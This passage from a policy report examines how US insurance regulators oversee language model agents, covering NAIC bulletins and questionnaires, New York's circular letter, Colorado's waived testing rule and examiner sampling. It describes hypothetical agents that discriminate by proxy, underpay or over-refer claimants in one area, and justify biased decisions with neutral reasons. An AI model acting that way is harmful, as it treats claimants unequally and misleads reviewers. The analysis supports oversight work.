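None of these lawsuits or surveys shows a deployed language model agent discriminating by proxy. *Huskey* comes closest, but the public court papers do not establish which tools State Farm used or whether any of them was a language model. NAIC's surveys count uses of AI and cover testing, but they do not compare how the systems treat different groups.

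Even if no such case had ever become public, that would barely change the odds that one exists. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely that some insurer's agent discriminates by proxy and that none does. If such discrimination had a 5 percent chance of becoming public by now, finding no public case should lower their estimate only from 50 to 49 percent:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 0.487

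The chance of discovery is unknown but probably low, in part because insurers treat their claims procedures as confidential. *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court required State Farm to hand over such procedures, but under court review. In *Huskey*, the court approved a confidentiality order and let both sides file some documents under seal, so a plaintiff can obtain evidence that the public never sees.

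Most insurers do not record race, so a racial gap may not appear in their internal reports. An insurer that never estimates race can therefore truthfully report finding no evidence of racial discrimination.

Claimants know even less. In the health survey, only 36 percent of insurers said they told consumers more about the data they use to decide claims than federal credit reporting law requires. A customer who waits three months for payment usually cannot find out how long a similar customer of another race waited. Wynn could make this comparison only because her neighbor had the same insurer and lost part of the same roof in the same storm.

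Lawsuits are also slow compared with changes in AI. *Huskey* concerns software that State Farm allegedly adopted by 2018, and in 2025 the parties were still disputing what that software is. If a case about an agent introduced in 2026 took as long, the insurer might have replaced the model several times before a plaintiff's expert could test it. The expert could then test the original model only if the insurer had kept it, along with a record of its decisions.

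## How regulators supervise insurers' AI, and what they can detect

State law lets an insurance department examine the insurers it licenses, so it can demand records that a plaintiff such as Jacqueline Huskey could spend years seeking in court. How much the department learns depends on what it asks for and what it has told insurers to record and test.

### Bulletins, and New York's circular letter

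In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state's insurance department can issue with or without changes. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written program covering governance, risk management, internal controls and AI systems from other companies. It encourages them to test for bias but doesn't prescribe a method.

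A bulletin explains how a regulator interprets existing law, without creating new law. Wisconsin's bulletin, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, 2025), reminds insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with the state's insurance laws, including those on unfair discrimination. Connecticut's bulletin largely follows the NAIC text and adds an annual certification for insurers based in the state. Connecticut relies on its existing statutory powers, according to *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI* (Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera, 2024). If an insurer ignores a bulletin, the regulator therefore still has to show that the insurer broke an underlying law.

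The NAIC bulletin defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates the standards the insurance department enforces. This limits what the bulletin can achieve against proxies, because a racial gap in premiums counts only if it is illegal. Under the traditional rule, a gap that comes from charging more in ZIP codes with costlier claims is usually legal, so an insurer could follow the bulletin carefully and never look for proxy discrimination.

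New York expects more. Its Department of Financial Services proposed a circular letter in January 2024 that combined parts of the NAIC bulletin with parts of Colorado's regulation, according to the legal blog InsureReinsure. The department issued the final version, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, that July. It covers AI systems and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing, and describes a three-step assessment. The insurer first checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate and lawful explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same business need.

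The letter suggests several measures for the first step. One is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favorable decisions by another's. The life insurer in the earlier example approved 72 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of White applicants, so its ratio is 72/80, or 0.90. New York sets no threshold, so the insurer has to judge whether 0.90 needs an explanation.

The search for alternatives suits language model agents well because nobody needs to know why the agent reacts to a detail. An insurer could give the agent each neighborhood's theft rate instead of its name, then check whether the gap shrinks and the decisions stay accurate. New York expects insurers to test a system before they start using it, at regular intervals afterwards, and after material changes. Insurers do not have to collect data on race and may infer it from data they already have. However,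 New York's letter does not cover claims, and like a bulletin it is guidance.

### Colorado's missing test

Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1, by contrast, is binding. It originally covered only life insurers. In August 2025 the state extended it to private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans, effective that October (InsureReinsure, *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation*, 2025). Auto and health insurers had to file a progress report by December 1, 2025, and comply fully by July 1, 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations*, 2025).

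The regulation requires insurers to have written principles for preventing unfair discrimination from external data and the models that use it. Insurers must also keep an inventory of those models and monitor them for drift, meaning a gradual change in performance. Section 5.A.11 requires insurers to describe the quantitative tests they run to detect unfair discrimination. But the state has never adopted the rule that would define those tests, and it has waived the requirement to describe them three times.

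Colorado first waived the description of testing in October 2024, after life insurers asked how they could report on tests that did not yet exist. A year later, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to reports due on December 1, 2025, but stated that later reports should include the description. The June 2026 version dropped that expectation. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, auto and health insurers can now omit the description until the state adopts testing rules for their line of business. The waiver apparently still applied when life insurers' next reports fell due on December 1, 2026, more than five years after the legislature passed the underlying act.

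The waiver affects only one item in an annual report. Insurers must still follow the rest of the regulation, the act still bans unfair discrimination, and a regulator can ask about testing in an examination. But an insurer can file a complete report without running any test that compares groups.

### An agent that reads only the application

Whether Colorado's rules apply to a model depends on the data it uses. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001*, an insurer that uses no external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS) in any insurance practice, directly or through a model, files an attestation instead of the full report. Few auto insurers could truthfully sign one, because credit scores are ECDIS and nearly all auto insurers use them where the law allows. A life insurer that underwrites from application forms and medical records might be able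 to.

Even an insurer that files the full report may have agents that the regulation does not cover. Suppose the nurse's auto insurer uses credit scores in its pricing formula and has a separate agent that recommends a tier after reading the application and the accompanying email. The formula belongs in the inventory, but the agent probably does not, because everything it reads came from the nurse.

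An agent that reads only traditional application material probably falls outside Colorado's ECDIS rules. A regulator could argue that the model's pretraining text is an external source, but the insurer would have a strong reply, because Colorado's examples of ECDIS are mostly facts about particular consumers. The general ban on unfair discrimination still applies to the agent, but nobody has to test whether it complies.

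An insurer can easily lose this exemption, because looking up a single applicant's court record would make its attestation false. It can't know whether the attestation is true unless it logs everything its agents retrieve. New York's letter depends less on whether an insurer uses external data, because it also covers AI systems. Colorado could do the same by requiring insurers to list every language model that recommends or makes decisions about customers, whatever data the model reads.

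### The NAIC's questionnaires

NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, formerly called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, is a set of optional questionnaires for regulators to use in examinations. The draft in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), which the group discussed on August 31, has four exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer reports | What a regulator would still not know |
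|---|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses in each area, such as underwriting, claims and fraud, and how many models affect consumers directly | How those models treat different groups |
| B | Its written program for governing AI, including testing, complaints and vendors | Whether the program has ever found or corrected a bias |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its version, purpose, testing and last test date | Test results by group, and the agent's prompt and tools |
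| D | Where it gets 24 types of data, from driving behavior to geocoding | What the model does with names and free text, which have no row |

Exhibit A counts generative and agentic models separately from generalized linear models and from other machine learning. A regulator could therefore learn that an insurer has, say, three generative or agentic models that affect claim decisions. NAIC's published surveys don't give that much detail about any named company.

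Some agents would be harder for regulators to see. Under the draft, a model has "direct consumer impact" if it makes a decision or suggests one to a person, while a system that only provides information counts as "support". An agent that summarizes claim files for adjusters would count as support, even though it influences what they see. The insurer would include it in its total but not among the models with direct consumer impact.

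Exhibit C covers only high-risk models, and the insurer sets the criteria for high risk. Exhibit D was evidently written for models that an insurer trains on its own tables. Under its instructions, companies leave a row blank if they did not use that type of data to develop the model. An insurer that rents a general language model doesn't know everything the model was trained on, and it could leave most rows blank even though the agent reads addresses and income every day. Regulators can add data types, and "text written by or about the customer" would be a useful addition.

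Ten states planned to take part in the pilot, according to NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026): Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana also joined, making twelve. The pilot began in March 2026 and was due to run through September. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them to insurers as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change the questions, which helps it investigate local concerns but makes the answers harder to compare across states.

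Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that industry groups heavily criticized the project. Drafting notes from early 2026 show some of the changes they obtained. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association apparently proposed a sentence clarifying that questions about a governance program do not create a requirement to have one. Another industry group had "material" added to several questions. The drafters also deleted "indirectly" from questions about systems that affect consumers or finances. These edits spare insurers from writing about trivial uses of AI, but deleting "indirectly" weakens scrutiny of tools such as the claim summarizer, whose effects on customers are mostly indirect.

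The insurers' answers are confidential under the law of the state that requests them. The NAIC scheduled two fall rounds of public comment on the draft and hoped to adopt a final version at its national meeting in Dallas on November 14–17, 2026. The outcome was still unclear in early December.

### Who answers for the underlying model

Most insurers rent language models or buy agents from software companies that rent them. The NAIC is drafting a separate framework for third-party data and models used in property and casualty pricing and underwriting. It would have vendors register and certify that they comply with the law, but it would not cover claims.

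The drafting group had received 11 comment letters by August 2026. According to the minutes of the NAIC's technology committee, commenters objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they could not control, and that protection for confidential filings was inadequate and varied between states. They also questioned whether registration would be voluntary if it came with restrictions on use, asked for an objective definition of a material change, and said the framework duplicated existing state filings.

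The first objection is strongest for the makers of general language models. A company that sells a roof-condition score to insurers knows what the score is for and can test it on houses, but the maker of a general model doesn't know which guidelines an insurer has put in the prompt, what files the agent reads or which databases it can search. It therefore could not sensibly certify that the agent's decisions comply with Michigan's auto insurance law. If the insurer bought the agent from an insurance software company, that company is the more natural one to register. The framework is therefore unlikely to cover the makers of general models unless its final definitions name them. Even then, a certificate about the model would show little about how an insurer's agent treats applicants.

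An insurer needs only three things from the maker: notice before the model changes, permission to test it, and continued access to the old version for comparison. In the presentation to regulators described earlier, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best noted that testing rights and notice of updates depend on vendor contracts and can be hard to obtain. A small insurer has little power to insist on either. A rule requiring these terms in every contract would strengthen its position, because the vendor could no longer turn to another insurer that didn't ask for them.

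Imsirovic also warned that many insurers may depend on the same provider. Customers in North can look for another insurer if one company's pricing formula is unfair to them, but if five insurers use agents built on the same model, and that model has learned a stereotype about North, all five may treat them worse. Examining a single company would not reveal this. The NAIC could look for it by comparing the vendors that companies name in Exhibit C, if the states agreed to share the answers.

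### Human review, and ways to stop an agent

Several states have limited automated denials in health insurance. A California law in force since January 2025 lets only a physician or another qualified health professional deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use AI in the process, but it must consider the patient's own medical history and must not discriminate directly or indirectly. Texas forbids using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part, but allows one for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually.

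These laws address the allegation in the suits against Cigna, Humana and UnitedHealth that nobody meaningfully reviewed the denials. They help less against unequal treatment, because a doctor who reviews one file can see whether the care is necessary but not whether the agent sends more files from one group for review. Unequal fraud referrals could also still occur under the Texas exception. The laws concern medical care, so they would not apply to the nurse's collision claim.

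Human review can also be a formality. Imsirovic told regulators that when he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop. He said he heard this mostly in conversation and had seen little documentation. He suggested asking insurers for an example in which a person challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. This is a good test of whether reviewers have any influence, but it does not reveal bias. The hiring experiments showed that a model can justify a biased decision with neutral reasons, and a conscientious reviewer may agree with them.

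Connecticut has gone beyond its 2024 bulletin. In September 2026 the state announced rules on insurers' use of AI in two public health plans, which have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). In early December it proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, along with mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

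The December proposal's mechanism to halt unauthorized actions would help if an agent issued a payment above its limit or opened a database it had no permission to use. An agent that offers claimants in North $300 too little is acting within its authority, so the mechanism would not stop it. The proposed testing could catch that agent, but only if insurers had to compare outcomes between groups or areas, because the agent could score well on a test of accuracy alone.

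California is surveying insurers on how they use and oversee AI. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the state will hold a public workshop on December 15 and that survey responses are due by December 30. The state will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards.

### Federal pressure, and a European comparison

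In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers burdensome. It criticized a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, referring to the state's general AI act of 2024, not its insurance act of 2021.

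An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override one, but under the McCarran-Ferguson Act it would probably have to make clear that it meant to override insurance law too. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that, six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled. The order may still make a cautious regulator slower to adopt a test that compares racial groups. But it does not explain Colorado's delay, because the state issued its first waiver more than a year before the order.

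The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not those for auto and home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must examine training data for bias, keep logs and provide for human oversight. Under strict conditions, they may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. American insurers that lack such data usually guess race from names. The developers' duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

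### Five questions for each instrument

The table compares the American instruments. Drafts and proposals could still change.

| Instrument | Does it cover agents? | Does it cover claims? | Does it require outcome tests by group? | Does it require retesting after a model or prompt change? | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Yes | Yes | No, it only encourages testing for bias | No fixed trigger | No |
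| New York circular letter | Yes, in underwriting and pricing | No | Expected, as guidance | Expected after material changes; prompts not named | No |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Only if they use ECDIS | Yes | Not until the state adopts a testing rule | Monitoring for drift, but no fixed trigger | No |
| NAIC supplement (draft) | Yes | Yes | No, it asks what tests the insurer runs | No, it asks for the last test date | No |
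| NAIC third-party framework (draft) | Unclear for general models | No | Unclear | Unclear; "material change" is in dispute | Unclear; confidentiality is in dispute |
| Connecticut proposal | Apparently | Yes | Unclear | Ongoing testing; triggers unclear | Unclear |
| Health human-review laws | Yes, for some medical denials | Health only | No | No fixed trigger | No |

New York comes closest to requiring what the experiments suggest is necessary, but its requirements apply only before a customer buys a policy. For claims, none of the instruments in force clearly requires an insurer to compare how its agent treats different groups. In one respect, the case for requiring this comparison is stronger for claims, because differences in risk can justify a gap in premiums but not a gap in payments for the same damage.

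Retesting is the other weak point. Imsirovic recommends that insurers decide in advance which changes will require a new test. A new model version is an obvious one, but he points out that a system can change while its model stays the same. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times the computing budget in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59 percent with no retraining. An underwriting agent with a larger budget could run more searches on each applicant and find more proxies, but the version number in Exhibit C would not change. It also would not change if the insurer rewrote the prompt, which was enough to produce large gaps in the hiring experiments.

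Regulators could require a new test after any change to the model, prompt, tools or budget. To limit the cost, they could ask for a short automated test after each change and a full one when the insurer switches to a new model or makes a major change to the agent's instructions.

### What an examiner would find

When regulators do not require outcome tests, they depend on complaints and reading files. Suppose an agent refers 10 percent of claimants in one area, North, and 5 percent in another, South, to fraud investigators, although the true fraud rates are equal. An examiner who pulls 50 claim files from each area will find, on average, about five referrals from North and two or three from South. Samples of this size have about a one in six chance of showing a statistically significant difference. For an 80 percent chance, the examiner would need about 430 files from each area.

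An examiner could count referrals in the insurer's database in minutes, whereas reading 860 files would take weeks. This comparison doesn't require data on anyone's race. If the examiner finds a large gap between areas, they would next compare rates of confirmed fraud and estimate the racial makeup of the two groups of claimants. A regulator could request the counts today under its ordinary examination powers, if the insurer has recorded which claims the agent referred.

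Regulators can more easily detect claim denials based on a misreading of the policy because these, like missed deadlines, are visible in a single file. Current supervision is therefore much better at catching an agent that is incompetent or careless with everyone than one that treats some people slightly less generously.

### Whether existing law is enough

One argument that existing supervision is enough is that an insurer is responsible for an agent's decisions, just as it is for an employee's. A ban on race-based rates applies whether a person, a formula or a language model sets the rate. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared agentic AI to a nonhuman employee who needs supervision, and insurance departments have long checked how companies supervise their staff. Imsirovic similarly argued that AI creates no separate category of risk, because its failures fit existing ones such as underwriting,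 operations and legal compliance.

Regulators also have a practical reason to wait before writing detailed rules. Imsirovic reported in August 2026 that agentic AI in insurance was mostly in early pilots, usually in less important roles such as answering common questions. Rules written now could suit those pilots badly and later systems even worse. Colorado's draft test shows the risk, since it relies on regression coefficients, which an agent does not have.

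A ban accomplishes little if nobody can tell when an insurer breaks it. Few customers can compare their treatment with a neighbor's, as Wynn did, and many insurers don't make that comparison either. In most states, the traditional standard also permits much proxy discrimination in pricing as long as the proxy predicts losses, so even perfect detection would not end it.

The first argument is right about prohibitions, at least for the clearest abuses. An agent that charges more because of a stereotype unrelated to losses, or pays less on identical claims, probably violates existing rules, so a separate ban on biased AI would add little. The second argument is right that evidence is missing. States could get much of it without a new theory of fairness by requiring insurers to log their agents' decisions, compare outcomes between groups and areas, repeat the comparison after significant changes,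 and give the figures to the insurance department. Some departments could probably ask for this now in individual examinations, but requiring it of all insurers would take a regulation or a statute. Accurate proxies in pricing are different because a legislature would first have to decide which ones to forbid.
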